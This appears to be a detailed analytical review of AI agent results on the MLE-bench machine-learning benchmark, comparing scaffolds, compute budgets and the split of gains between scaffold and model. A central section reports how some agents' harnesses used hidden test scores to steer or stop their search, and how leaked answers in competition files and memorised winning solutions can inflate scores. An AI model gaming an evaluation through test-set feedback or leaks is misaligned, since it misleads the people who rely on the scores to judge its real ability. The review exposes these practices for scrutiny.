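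With the model and hardware unchanged, this raised the percentile rank from 56.8% to 71.8% after 24 hours and from 56.3% to 76.0% after 72 hours, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points.

If the search had overfitted, choosing the submission by the scores that guided the search should have worked worse than choosing it by the untouched 10%. The two methods gave almost the same results, and neither declined over 72 hours. Noise and inconsistent scoring therefore better explain the earlier decline, at least for runs of this length. In the example above, scoring A, B and C on the same examples would give them much of the same error, which wouldn't change their order. AIRA₂ still ended about four percentile points below what a perfect choice of submission would have scored, and it gave up a fifth of its training data for the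 more reliable scores.

### Memory across branches and long runs

The summary of earlier attempts in AIDE's prompts seems to contribute little, since the medal rate stayed almost the same when Toledo and colleagues switched the summary off. Other teams expected memory to help more if the scaffold chose its contents better.

ML-Master, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs three searches in parallel on different branches of one tree. Before the model writes a new script, it receives the results and main insights from the script it is about to change and from sibling scripts in other branches. Liu, Cai and colleagues (*ML-Master*, 2025) included the material from the current script to keep the work coherent, and the material from sibling scripts to stop the branches from repeating each other. The scaffold inserts this material into the model's reasoning instead of its instructions.

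ML-Master uses tree search, with a reward that replaces the raw validation score:

- A defective script gets −1.
- A working script gets one point for each of these that applies: it sets a new best score, it repairs a fault in its parent, or it completes a round of improvements.

These points work with any competition's scoring formula. But a tiny improvement earns as many points as a large one, and a script with a lucky score sets a record that better scripts may then fail to beat. Liu and colleagues published no ablations, so how much the memory contributed to ML-Master's 29.3% is unknown. *ScienceFlow* describes a later agent, MLEvolve, that replaces the tree with a graph so that the model can combine scripts from distant branches.

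ML-Master 2.0 is designed to keep code, logs and error messages from filling the model's context window over a long run. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's three stores. The first keeps full logs for the current research plan, a set of ideas that the agent tries in parallel. When the agent finishes a plan, the model summarizes its logs in the second store, noting, for example, that a larger image model made the decisive difference. The third contains general lessons from other Kaggle competitions, which the agent looks up at the start. On one task, this kept the prompt to about 70,000 tokens, when the full history was more than 200,000.

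The team ran an ablation on the Low tasks, with a single run for each version:

| Version of ML-Master 2.0 | Medals in 22 tasks | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16 | 72.7% |
| Without summaries of finished plans | 13 | 59.1% |
| Without lessons from other competitions | 12 | 54.5% |
| Without the first store | 5 | 22.7% |

The last row is weak evidence about memory, because that version also lost the ability to run its code and revise it. The other two differences are three and four medals in one run each, and chance could account for much of them. The version without summaries also beat the median human entry in 81.8% of the tasks, the same share as the complete agent. Summaries also carry a risk, because once the scaffold has removed the detailed logs from the prompt, the model can no longer check a wrong conclusion against them.

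### Improving one component at a time

An AIDE improvement can change any part of the script, so the model may move from data preparation to the choice of predictor before it has explored either properly. Google's *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses two nested loops to make the model concentrate on one part.

The agent starts from a script that combines several predictors found through a web search. In the outer loop, the model runs an ablation on this script by writing a test program that switches off or alters each of several parts in turn and measures how the validation score changes. The agent then selects the block of code with the largest effect, such as the one that constructs input features. In the inner loop, the model tries a series of plans for that block only and sees the score of each earlier plan. The scaffold keeps the best version if it beats the current script,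 and the outer loop moves on to another block.

MLE-STAR runs this procedure several times in parallel, and each run produces a finished script. It then looks for a good way to combine the scripts' predictions, starting with a simple method such as averaging and revising it over several rounds. Combining predictions helps when the scripts make different mistakes.

A further check looks for data leakage, such as a script that fills in missing training values with statistics from the test data. It examines only the block that prepares the data, so it can miss leakage elsewhere in the script. The two loops can also miss improvements that require changing two blocks together, because changing either one alone may lower the score and lead the agent to discard that change. Every choice relies on the validation score, so the agent can select a lucky result at any stage.

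### Separate roles for research and development

Microsoft's R&D-Agent divides the work between two roles. The research role uses earlier results to propose what to try next, and the development role turns the proposal into working code. Liu and colleagues classify its search as several chains of attempts that the agent later merges.

This split allows a different model for each role. Microsoft's leaderboard entry of August 2025 combined o3 with GPT-4.1 and scored slightly below AIRA-dojo's entry with o3.

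With o1-preview, R&D-Agent won more medals than AIDE, and almost all the extra ones were gold. R&D-Agent's gold rate was 14.4% and AIDE's was 9.4%, while their silver and bronze rates each differed by less than half a percentage point. R&D-Agent's share of valid submissions was only slightly higher, at 86.1% compared with 82.8%, so its advantage came mainly from better predictions. This could be due to the separate roles, the parallel chains or the different machine, and their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

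The later entry with GPT-5 made valid submissions in only 53.3% of competitions, exactly 40 of the 75 in every run. It won medals in about two thirds of those. A fault that kept the agent from finishing certain competitions would explain this consistency better than chance.

### Counting the cost of each experiment

AIDE chooses between working scripts by score alone. Suppose one script reaches 85.0% after half an hour of training and another reaches 85.1% after five hours. AIDE would continue with the second, and with ten hours left it could test two variations of that script instead of 20 variations of the first.

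Google's agent MARS, described in *MARS* (2026), uses a Monte Carlo tree search. The reward depends on a script's running time as well as its validation score, so the search favours branches that make good use of the remaining hours. But some competitions need a large predictor and long training, and a search that favours quick results may abandon that approach too early.

### Letting the model run its own commands

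In AIDE, the model answers a prompt with a finished script and can't run anything itself. Many agents from 2026 let the model open files, run short tests and read the output while it works. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' ablation, adding this ability raised AIRA₂'s percentile rank by 5.5 points after 3 hours, 3.2 after 24 hours and 2.3 after 72. The advantage shrank because the older method passes error messages from one attempt to the next and so reaches similar solutions, but more slowly.

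Brilliantov and colleagues found a much bigger effect when they compared single attempts of up to six hours. For strong models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, access to commands made more difference than any other change in their study. They then removed the search rule as well. Their agent Malena runs for a single 24-hour session in which the model decides what to try, and the scaffold only prompts it to continue whenever it stops. Malena had a significantly higher medal rate than any of the four search rules they had tested.

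Malena also lost less when choosing which script to submit. Its submission scored 1.9 percentile points below the best script it had produced, compared with a gap of 6.8 points for a series of independent attempts. This is probably because one long session can keep using the same validation code.

Adding more agents didn't improve Malena's results. On 14 competitions, Malena alone won medals on 55.7% of its attempts. When it could delegate work to helpers, the rate was 45.2%, and with three copies running in parallel it was 52.4%. When the three copies could also send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%. Much of that drop came from choosing the wrong submission, since picking the best one from each of those runs would have given 53.0%.

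Command access alone was not enough for GPT-4o, which often stopped early in OpenHands. Malena's reminders prevent that failure, and newer models have had much more training in using such tools.

### Gains reported against older agents

The ablations in AIRA-dojo, AIRA₂ and ML-Master 2.0 each changed one part and kept the model and the hours fixed. The largest gains in the literature come from comparisons between whole agents:

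| Newer agent | Older agent | Tasks | Medal rates | What else complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | AIDE | all 75 | 16.9% → 22.4% | same model, different machine |
| ML-Master | AIDE | all 75 | 14.7% → 29.3% | same model, only one run of AIDE |
| MLE-STAR | best older agent in its paper | Low | 25.8% → 63.6% | web search; AIDE had already reached 35.9% with o1-preview |
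| ML-Master 2.0 | ML-Master | all 75 | 29.3% → 56.4% | newer model, twice the hours, two GPUs, lessons from other competitions |
| MARS | AIRA-dojo | High | 31.1% → 37.8% | same model, three medals in 45 attempts |

A weak result for the older agent can exaggerate such a gain even when the model is the same. AIDE with DeepSeek-R1 won medals on 27.3% of the Low tasks in Liu and colleagues' single run, but on 39.8% when Toledo and colleagues ran it on a faster GPU. ML-Master won medals on 48.5% of them, which is 21 points above the first figure but only 9 above the second. The second comparison may understate ML-Master's advantage, because it had a slower GPU and half the time that AIDE had in Toledo and colleagues' tests.

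Brilliantov and colleagues avoided these problems by running four published scaffolds themselves (MLEvolve, AiScientist, Arbor and ScienceFlow) with the same hardware, hours and models. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, none of the four outperformed Malena with any of the strongest models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve had a higher average than Malena, though the confidence intervals for their medal rates overlapped. A fixed search procedure may therefore still help a weaker model, which would fit the gains teams measured with 2024 and 2025 models.

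## Hardware, hours, outside knowledge and leaked test information

An agent can score higher without a better model or search program if it has more time, faster hardware, advice collected from outside the competition, or access to the hidden test results. Entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard differed in all of these.

### Attempts, hours and GPUs in the first experiments

Chan and colleagues measured how extra resources affected agents that used AIDE. Extra attempts helped most. With one attempt, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. With eight attempts, it reached 34.1%, counting a medal on any attempt. GPT-4o went from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six.

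These figures use a measure called pass@k, the share of competitions in which at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If an agent attempts a competition n times and wins a medal in c of those attempts, then

pass@k = average over all competitions of (1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. For o1-preview, n was 16. A competition where one of the 16 attempts won a medal counts as 6.25% in the ordinary medal rate but as 50% in pass@8, because half of all possible groups of eight include the winning attempt.

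If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won at least one medal in 77% of competitions. The actual figure was less than half that, so its medals must have been concentrated in certain competitions, and repeated attempts helped little in the others.

Pass@8 also overstates the benefit of eight attempts for someone without the answers, who has to choose one submission by its validation score and will sometimes choose the wrong one. Later agents seem to gain less from repeated attempts. Keeping the best of ScienceFlow's three runs in each competition would have added only 1.8 points.

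GPT-4o gained less from a longer run than from repeated attempts. Chan and colleagues gave it 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and raised the limit on candidate solutions from 500 to 5,000. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, or about 2.3 more medals per pass through the benchmark. They graded AIDE's preferred script every hour. Many medals came in the first few hours, and the rest came slowly. The count sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning script with a worse one.

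The number of GPUs made no clear difference to GPT-4o's medal rate, which was 8.7% ± 0.5 with one GPU, 10.2% ± 2.0 with two and 9.1% ± 1.0 with none. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Since GPT-4o did as well without a GPU, most of its medals probably came from predictors small enough to train on CPUs.

These results come from a 2024 model in a scaffold that tests one script after another. Later scaffolds can run several scripts at once on separate GPUs, and newer models are better at writing code for large predictors. ScienceFlow estimates that its agent would lose 6.6 points with one GPU instead of two.

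### The audit of March 2026

In late March 2026, a GitHub user compared the papers, code and submission requests behind all 28 results on MLE-bench's main leaderboard and posted the comparison as issue 138 in the benchmark's repository. The machines ranged from one V100 GPU with 12 processor cores to two H100s with 48 cores, and the time limits ranged from 12 to 36 hours. Of the 22 results that followed OpenAI's own, only Operand's was produced on the recommended machine.

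The auditor got some of the hardware comparisons wrong. The post puts the computing power of two H100s at up to seven times that of one V100. But its figure of 3.4 for one H100 is relative to an A100, which is faster than a V100, so the true ratio is higher. The post also says Baidu's machine had nearly three times the recommended number of cores and over twice the recommended memory. OpenAI recommends 36 cores and 440 GB, so Baidu's machine, with 64 cores and 500 GB, had 1.8 times the cores and 1.1 times the memory.

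Two teams, Fractal and Google, submitted pairs of results with the same model but different resources:

| Agent and model | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Other known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours, one H100: 52.0% | 24 hours, one H100: 61.3% | 9.3 | none |
| MLE-STAR-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 hours, one V100: 38.7% | 24 hours, two A100s: 44.0% | 5.3 | new version of the scaffold |
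| MARS and MARS+, Gemini 3 Pro | 24 hours, one A100: 56.0% | 24 hours, two H100s: 62.7% | 6.7 | new version of the scaffold, four times the cores |

The cleanest comparison comes from PiEvolve, which, with twice the time, won seven more medals per pass, five of them on Medium tasks. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o in AIDE gained about two medals from four times the time. The two agents started from different points, but the contrast suggests that the early experiments underestimate how much a newer agent gains from extra hours.

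### Web search and stored advice

The auditor found that 15 of the 22 later results used knowledge from outside the competition's files. Four did not, and three came from teams that had published too little to tell. MLE-STAR, MARS+ and Leeroo's agent KAPSO search the web during a run. MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0 start with stored advice, such as which predictors suit which kind of task.

KAPSO also has its own knowledge base, drawn from more than 2,000 widely used code repositories for data work and machine learning (Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani, 2026, *KAPSO*). At the start of a run, KAPSO looks for a repository that fits the task. If the match is good enough, the agent starts from that code instead of an empty template. When a script crashes, KAPSO uses the error message to look up likely causes and alternative code.

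Agents may not look up other people's solutions, and Chan and colleagues also asked teams to report any full or partial Kaggle solutions included in their prompts. The boundary is hard to draw, because advice that a certain image model works well on X-rays is ordinary professional knowledge unless it comes from the winner's account of an X-ray competition, which makes it part of a solution. The auditor wrote that web searches had retrieved winning solutions as well as strong current models, but gave no example of a winning solution.

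The benefit of outside knowledge is also uncertain. ML-Master 2.0 won four fewer medals on the Low tasks without its lessons from other competitions, but that result came from a single run.

### How hidden scores can steer a search or stop it

Kaggle splits a competition's test data into a public and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and medals are based on their scores on the private part. MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard because Chan and colleagues found that some human entries had overfitted to the public one.

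MLE-bench agents should not see test scores, but teams run the benchmark on their own machines, which also store the answers. The official format checker runs the grading code and discards the score. A reader of BenMyoung's submission pointed out that another command in the same package prints the score, the medal thresholds and the medal won. If a scaffold calls that command and uses the output, the agent gets feedback from the test set.

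A hidden score can steer the search through the choice of which script to revise next. In Wan, Dai and colleagues' *LoongFlow* (2025), the probability of choosing script *i* is

P(i) = exp(Rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ / τ)

where Rᵢ is the script's score and the sum runs over all stored scripts. With a small τ, the best script almost always wins. With a large τ, the choice is nearly random. LoongFlow raises τ when the stored scripts become too similar.

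The formula works with any score, so its effect depends on which score is used as R. In the earlier example of three scripts, script A had the best test accuracy (86.0%, against 85.0% for B and C), but C had the best validation accuracy. If τ is one percentage point, A has a 30% chance of being selected when R is the validation score and a 58% chance when R is the test score. Using test scores gives this advantage every time the agent chooses a script, so the search spends more time on scripts with higher test accuracy.

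The evaluator in Famou-Agent's published code goes further, according to the audit. It passes the test score through the function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which gives a number between 0 and 1, and then adds 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for silver or 3 for gold, so any script with a medal outranks every script without one. If bronze requires 85.5% accuracy, a script with 84% gets 0.70 and a script with 86% gets 1.70. Without the bonus, the two would differ by only 0.004.

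KAPSO's code checks the hidden score of every valid submission and ends the run as soon as one earns a medal. The auditor considered this fundamentally different from letting scores guide the search, but it can raise the medal rate almost as much. If the agent submits the script that ended the run, it earns a medal whenever any script it produced would have earned one. Picking the final script by its hidden score has the same effect, and doing so added 9 to 13 points in Toledo and colleagues' experiments.

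No one has measured how much KAPSO gained from its stopping rule. Its 50.7% is the first leaderboard result with Gemini 3 Pro. If the stopping rule inflated that score, later growth with the model was larger than it appears on the leaderboard.

### The evidence on each agent

| Agent | Use of hidden results | Evidence | OpenAI's placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famou-Agent | test score and medal guide the search (the team denies this) | published code | main leaderboard |
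| LoongFlow | test score guides the search and can stop it | published code | separate list |
| KAPSO | a medal stops the run | code and paper | main leaderboard |
| Disarray | yes-or-no feedback, according to a press report | the team's own disclosure, no code | separate list |

Famou-Agent's case is the most disputed. Baidu's team said that all feedback came from a validation set it had split off itself. The agent's three leaderboard entries link to the same repository, and the auditor found no code in any of its 86 saved versions that scored scripts on validation data. The programs the agent wrote did not calculate a validation score either. In February 2026 other users raised concerns about test-set feedback, and on 15 March the team emptied the repository, although copies survive. By the time of the audit, the team had published no code to support its statement.

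However, the published code may not be the code behind the later entries. In the thread on Dalpha's submission, BenMyoung said that the link for Famou-Agent 2.0 led to version 1. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Baidu's own description, doesn't settle the question, because it describes an evolutionary search that ranks programs by a fitness score, which a team could compute on either validation or test data. The code is strong evidence about the version Baidu published but weaker evidence about the 59.6% and 64.4% results. Logs from those runs would help settle the matter.

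OpenAI's checks were unlikely to catch the use of test-set feedback, because a grading report lists final scores and medals and would look the same with or without it. When GZL11 (2025) submitted Famou-Agent's first result, a maintainer asked why its score on High tasks was identical in all three runs. The team replied that the agent had won medals in the same five competitions each time. The maintainer accepted this, asked for a change in how the files were stored, and added the result a week after submission.

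The facts about LoongFlow are little disputed. A reader of hundredwz's submission traced the test score through the code and wrote that the team had acknowledged the practice in an earlier discussion. He argued that the agent was in effect training on the test set, because a longer run extracts more information about the answers. Another reader replied that nobody could rule out the same practice in agents without public code.

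Disarray's team disclosed test-set feedback but published no code, so outsiders can't check how it worked. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot on the AI Agent*, an article that praises Baidu, describes calls to external data sources, yes-or-no feedback from the private test set and an error of exactly zero on satellite positioning tasks. Yes-or-no feedback alone is unlikely to produce exact positions. A known fault in the benchmark is a better explanation, because the test files of the smartphone positioning competition contain information that makes a perfect score easy.

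Machine Heart reports that Famou-Agent 2.0 reached 64.4% without private feedback or external data, but does not mention the published code. The audit lists outside knowledge for all three Famou-Agent entries. Li and colleagues describe an expert knowledge base as an optional part of the system.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first added a "Known Leakage" column to the leaderboard. According to OpenAI's footnote, a tick meant that the team itself had reported using leaked test labels. Only LoongFlow and Disarray had ticks. OpenAI then moved both to a separate list, on 23 March 2026 according to Machine Heart.

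The auditor was responding to that move, and argued that OpenAI had penalised two teams for openness while treating everyone else as compliant. Of the 28 results on the main leaderboard, 15 came with complete code, eight had partial material, and five had neither code nor a technical report. The auditor proposed a single leaderboard with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. The reader who had objected to LoongFlow wanted separate lists, because a search guided by the answers no longer measures how well an agent's predictors work on new data.

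warlockee's submission, made after OpenAI paused the leaderboard in April, carries a declaration that the agent received no test-set feedback. A false declaration would be harder to excuse than silence, but OpenAI still depends on the team's word unless it also gets code or logs. Famou-Agent and KAPSO were still on the main leaderboard in the copy from August 2026.

### Competition files that contain the answers

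An agent can also find test answers without any access to the grader. OpenAI lists four competitions whose public files leak them:

- In a competition on recognising gestures, the test files contain the labels.
- In the smartphone positioning competition, log files make a perfect score easy.
- In the kidney tissue competition, files that accompany the images allow a nearly perfect score.
- In Random Acts of Pizza, where the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, one field names the giver.

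An agent can benefit from leaked test information without deliberately cheating. A standard learning algorithm trained on every field in the pizza data will learn to predict success from the giver's name. Agents that inspect more files are also more likely to come across a leak, so a better scaffold may gain more from leaks.

Not every agent exploited them. In warlockee's run, Orze won only silver in the pizza competition, where perfect predictions would have earned gold. The four tasks can add at most 5.3 points to a medal rate, which is small compared with the record's 47-point rise. MLE-bench Lite includes only one of the four, the pizza task, so the limit there is 4.5 points. OpenAI postponed the repairs until version 2 to keep existing results comparable, and asked teams to include the faulty tasks in their scores in the meantime.

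### Whether models remember the competitions

The competitions are public, so a model that appears to work out a winning solution may have memorized it. Chan and colleagues ran two tests for this on GPT-4o.

In the first test, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar each competition was to GPT-4o's base model, the version before training as an assistant. They calculated the average probability the model gave to each successive token in the competition page and its five most popular discussion posts, which were often written by winners. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text that was in their training data. They found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance across the competitions.

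For the second test, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove Kaggle's name, the competition's name and unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals on 8.4% ± 1.0 of its attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% ± 0.6 with the originals. Given the uncertainty, these results cannot rule out a drop of about two points, a quarter of GPT-4o's score. They also didn't change the datasets, so a model could still have recognised a competition from its data.

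They also compared the code of every medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks for that competition and found no plagiarism. Such a comparison can miss a strategy that was copied without its code.

Other models showed hints of memorisation. GPT-4's base model could continue the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic competition after seeing its first few rows, though that competition is not one of the 75 tasks. Chan and colleagues also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because its API kept blocking answers as "recitation".

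A later example comes from Cobra Agent, which runs on newer Gemini models. A reader of BenMyoung's submission found that its code for the AI4Code competition shared six design choices with the first-place solution from 2022, including predicting each text cell's relative position and processing a whole notebook as one sequence. The second-place solution had used a very different design. The reader accepted that a model could have reproduced the winning approach from its training data, but asked whether the scaffold contained solution templates. Dalpha has not answered in the thread.

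GPT-4o's results are therefore weak evidence about the models used to score above 60%. But memory alone can't explain why scores grow when the model is unchanged, because its training data is unchanged too. For memory to contribute, a later scaffold would have to get the model to use more of what it memorized, for example by asking for several different approaches.

### What would help with a new problem

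Some of these causes of higher scores would also help a hospital use a new set of scans to build a predictor for future patients.

| Cause of a higher score | Would it help the hospital? |
|---|---|
| More hours or faster hardware | Yes, if the hospital can pay for them |
| Several attempts | Partly, since it must choose between them by validation score |
| Web search or stored advice about methods | Yes |
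| Solutions to the benchmark's own competitions | Only where its problem closely resembles one of them |
| Techniques remembered from training | Yes, if they suit the new data |
| Remembered test answers | No |
| Test-set feedback | No, because nobody knows the future patients' outcomes |
| Leaks in the competition files | No |

The answer on feedback would be different for a task whose real goal can be measured during the search. Li and colleagues also used their agent to write faster GPU code. They could time each program and use the result to guide the next revision, as any user with the same hardware could. A hospital building a medical predictor can collect more labelled scans for validation, but it can't score the predictor on patients whose outcomes are still unknown.

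## Dividing the growth between scaffold and model

Most of the later MLE-bench results combined a newer scaffold with a newer model. Dividing the gain between them by subtraction also requires scores for mixed pairs, such as the old scaffold with the new model, and teams rarely publish those scores.

### Two orders and their average

Write s(m, a) for the medal rate of model *m* in scaffold *a*. Let m₀ and a₀ be the old model and scaffold, and m₁ and a₁ the new ones. The total gain is s(m₁, a₁) − s(m₀, a₀). There are two ways to get from the old pair to the new one by changing one thing at a time:

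| Order | Scaffold's part | Model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold first | s(m₀, a₁) − s(m₀, a₀) | s(m₁, a₁) − s(m₀, a₁) |
| Model first | s(m₁, a₁) − s(m₁, a₀) | s(m₁, a₀) − s(m₀, a₀) |

Each row adds up to the total gain. The rows disagree if the new scaffold helps one model more than the other, and the size of the disagreement is the interaction:

I = s(m₁, a₁) − s(m₁, a₀) − s(m₀, a₁) + s(m₀, a₀)

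A positive interaction means that the new scaffold and the new model together raise the score by more than the sum of what each adds alone. If they are changed one at a time, all of the interaction is credited to whichever is changed second.

A common compromise is to average the two orders, which gives half of the interaction to each side:

scaffold's average part = ½ [s(m₀, a₁) − s(m₀, a₀) + s(m₁, a₁) − s(m₁, a₀)]

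This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It treats the scaffold and the model alike, but it is still a convention. If a scaffold only works with a model that is good at running its own commands, neither would have produced the gain alone, and no formula can determine which of them really produced it.

The method extends to more causes but requires more measurements. Adding the run budget as a third factor creates six possible orders and requires measuring eight combinations.

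### A grid with all four scores

No two scaffolds on the official leaderboard have both been run with the same two models, so the leaderboard never provides all four scores. Google's *MARS* provides them by running three scaffolds with the same two models on all 75 competitions, three times each, with 24 hours on one A100 GPU and 12 processor cores.

| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
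| AIDE | 23.1 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 2.5 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4 ± 1.2 | 37.8 ± 2.5 |
| MARS | 43.1 ± 1.6 | 56.0 ± 1.5 |

Going from AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro to MARS with Gemini 3 Pro adds 32.9 points. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 20.0 of those points, or 61%. If the model changes first, the scaffold adds 23.6, or 72%. The scaffold's average share is 66%. The two scaffold gains differ by 3.6 points (the interaction), with a standard error of about 3.4, so MARS may well have helped both models equally.

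The grid allows the same calculation for two other changes of scaffold:

| Change of scaffold | Total gain | Scaffold's share, scaffold first | Scaffold's share, model first | Average | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE to AIRA-dojo | 14.7 | 9% | 37% | 23% | +4.1 |
| AIRA-dojo to MARS | 31.6 | 59% | 58% | 58% | −0.5 |
| AIDE to MARS | 32.9 | 61% | 72% | 66% | +3.6 |

The scaffold's average share ranges from 23% to 66% across the rows, even though the models, tasks and hardware are the same in each. A share therefore applies only to one pair of changes and isn't a general estimate of how much scaffolds matter on MLE-bench.

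The grid has weaknesses too. The MARS team ran its competitors' scaffolds as well as its own, and it knew its own best. The systems also ran for equal hours, but MARS cost $60.5 to run and AIRA-dojo $39.0. The extra spending doesn't explain all of MARS's advantage, since a four-hour version cost only $9.6 and still won medals on 28.4% of its attempts, 4 points more than AIRA-dojo won in 24 hours.

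### From AIDE with o1-preview to R&D-Agent with GPT-5

The leaderboard has three of the four scores needed for this change:

| Scaffold | o1-preview | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 17.12 | no entry |
| R&D-Agent | 22.40 | 35.11 |

The total gain is 17.99 points. If the scaffold is changed first, it accounts for 5.28 points, or 29%, and the model accounts for the other 12.71. In log-odds, the three scores are −1.58, −1.24 and −0.61, and the scaffold's share is 35%. The share is larger on this scale because a one-point gain near 20% multiplies the odds of a medal by more than a one-point gain near 30%.

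Noise between runs gives the 29% a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but the empty cell adds much more uncertainty. If AIDE with GPT-5 would have scored *x*, the scaffold's average contribution is ½ (5.28 + 35.11 − *x*).

| Assumed score of AIDE with GPT-5 | Scaffold's average share |
|---|---|
| 17.12, the same as with o1-preview | 65% |
| 23.1, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AIDE | 48% |
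| 29.83, the score that makes the interaction zero | 29% |
| 32.4, the score of Gemini 3 Pro in AIDE | 22% |
| 35.11, the same as in R&D-Agent | 15% |

The two Gemini scores come from the MARS team's grid. They can't replace the missing score because they belong to other models and those runs used an A100 GPU for 24 hours, while R&D-Agent with GPT-5 used an older V100 for 12 hours. They still suggest that the extremes of 15% and 65% are unlikely.

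Even 35.11% isn't a firm upper limit, because R&D-Agent with GPT-5 made no valid submission in 35 of the 75 competitions, and AIDE might have avoided those failures. If AIDE with GPT-5 had scored 40.4%, the scaffold's average share would be zero.

Three runs of AIDE with GPT-5 at the standard time limit would take 5,400 GPU hours. Brilliantov and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $24 to $85 a day, so the runs would cost $5,400 to $19,000 before model calls. A large laboratory could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on measuring an old scaffold that nobody expects to set a record.

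### The Famou-Agent entries

Baidu's three entries also change one component at a time. Famou-Agent scored 43.56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Famou-Agent 2.0 scored 59.56% with the same model, and version 2.0 scored 64.44% with Gemini 3 Pro. The new scaffold accounts for 16.00 of the 20.88 points gained, or 77% (76% in log-odds). All three entries had 24 hours on the same type of machine, so the budget doesn't distort this comparison.

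The missing score is for the first Famou-Agent with Gemini 3 Pro. If that score is between 43.56% and 64.44%, the scaffold's average share of the growth is between 38% and 88%.

The disputed use of hidden test scores could distort the scaffold's share of the growth. If it raised all three entries' scores by the same number of points, the share would not change. But if it added 10 points to both version 2.0 scores and none to the earlier entry's score, the scaffold's share would be 55% once those points were removed.

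The two chains also differ in where the gains came from. This table gives the scaffold's share, with the scaffold changed first, for each group of tasks:

| Chain | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview to R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 38% | 4% | 66% | 29% |
| Famou-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to version 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 77% | 75% | 77% |

On Medium tasks, R&D-Agent raised o1-preview's medal rate by half a percentage point, and switching the model to GPT-5 raised it by another 12 points. The 66% figure for High tasks means little, because the total gain there was fewer than two medals per pass.

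Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised Famou-Agent 2.0's score by only 4.9 points. In the MARS team's grid, the same replacement added 9.3 points in AIDE, 12.9 in MARS and 13.4 in AIRA-dojo. Baidu may have fitted version 2.0 closely to the older model, or the agent may already have been winning most of the medals within reach. Test-set feedback, if there was any, could also have made up for some of the older model's weaknesses. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

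### A rough division of the whole rise

The 47-point rise from AIDE with o1-preview to the current leader is harder to divide between scaffold and model, because no series of leaderboard entries connects those two systems by changing only the scaffold or only the model at each step.

The MARS team's runs make it possible to divide the growth up to an agent slightly below the record. AIDE scored 17.12% with o1-preview and 32.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, and MARS scored 56.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 15.3 of the 38.9 points gained, or 39%, and the scaffold accounts for the other 61%. The model's share also includes the effect of a change of machine, from an A10 GPU with 36 processor cores to a faster A100 with 12.

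The missing score is for MARS with o1-preview, a model that OpenAI has withdrawn. That score would probably be between AIDE's 17.12% and the 43.1% that MARS reached with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, the scaffold's average share of the rise is between 30% and 64%. Both the scaffold and the model therefore contributed substantially, but the evidence doesn't show which contributed more.

### Which agents get published

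Teams submit agents that do well. A new scaffold that scored below AIDE with the same model would rarely reach the leaderboard, so nearly all the recorded scaffold changes are improvements. The leaderboard also has few results for old scaffolds with new models, because teams gain nothing by running them. Most of the missing scores are therefore the ones needed for the formulas.

Picking the best of many results also makes luck look like progress. Suppose ten teams build scaffolds that are no better than the old one, and each result has a random error of 1.2 points, which is typical of recent leaderboard entries. On average, the best of the ten will score 1.8 points above the old scaffold. That is small compared with Famou-Agent's gain of 16 points, but about a third of R&D-Agent's gain of 5.28.

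Because of the rest of the selection effect, published results overstate how much a typical new scaffold adds. This isn't a problem when the question is how far outsiders can raise a released model's score, since the best scaffold is then the right one to look at.

Coding benchmarks have the same gaps. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair 500 faults in real software projects. Only 61 submissions named a single usable model, and these covered just 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings of their 34 scaffolds and 30 models.

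Liu and colleagues tested for an interaction between scaffold and model wherever they could find all four scores, and it was statistically significant in six of nine cases. In two of them, the scaffold that was better with one model was worse with the other. An average share of the growth credited to the scaffold or the model would hide these reversals.

Estimates from sparse data can also depend on a few entries. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) splits the variation in agents' scores on several benchmarks into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the task and their combinations. When it left out one benchmark-scaffold pairing at a time, the estimate of the scaffold's own effect was among those that changed most.

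### Tuning and changing budgets

Developers can see the MLE-bench tasks and grade their agents on them as often as they like. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a project that did this on the 22 Low tasks. The developers saw the grades between versions of their agent and used them to decide what to build next, and the project's headline figure counts the best medal recorded for each task. Some of what a team learns this way will help with any prediction problem and some will help only with these 22 tasks, but the subtraction counts both as growth from the scaffold.

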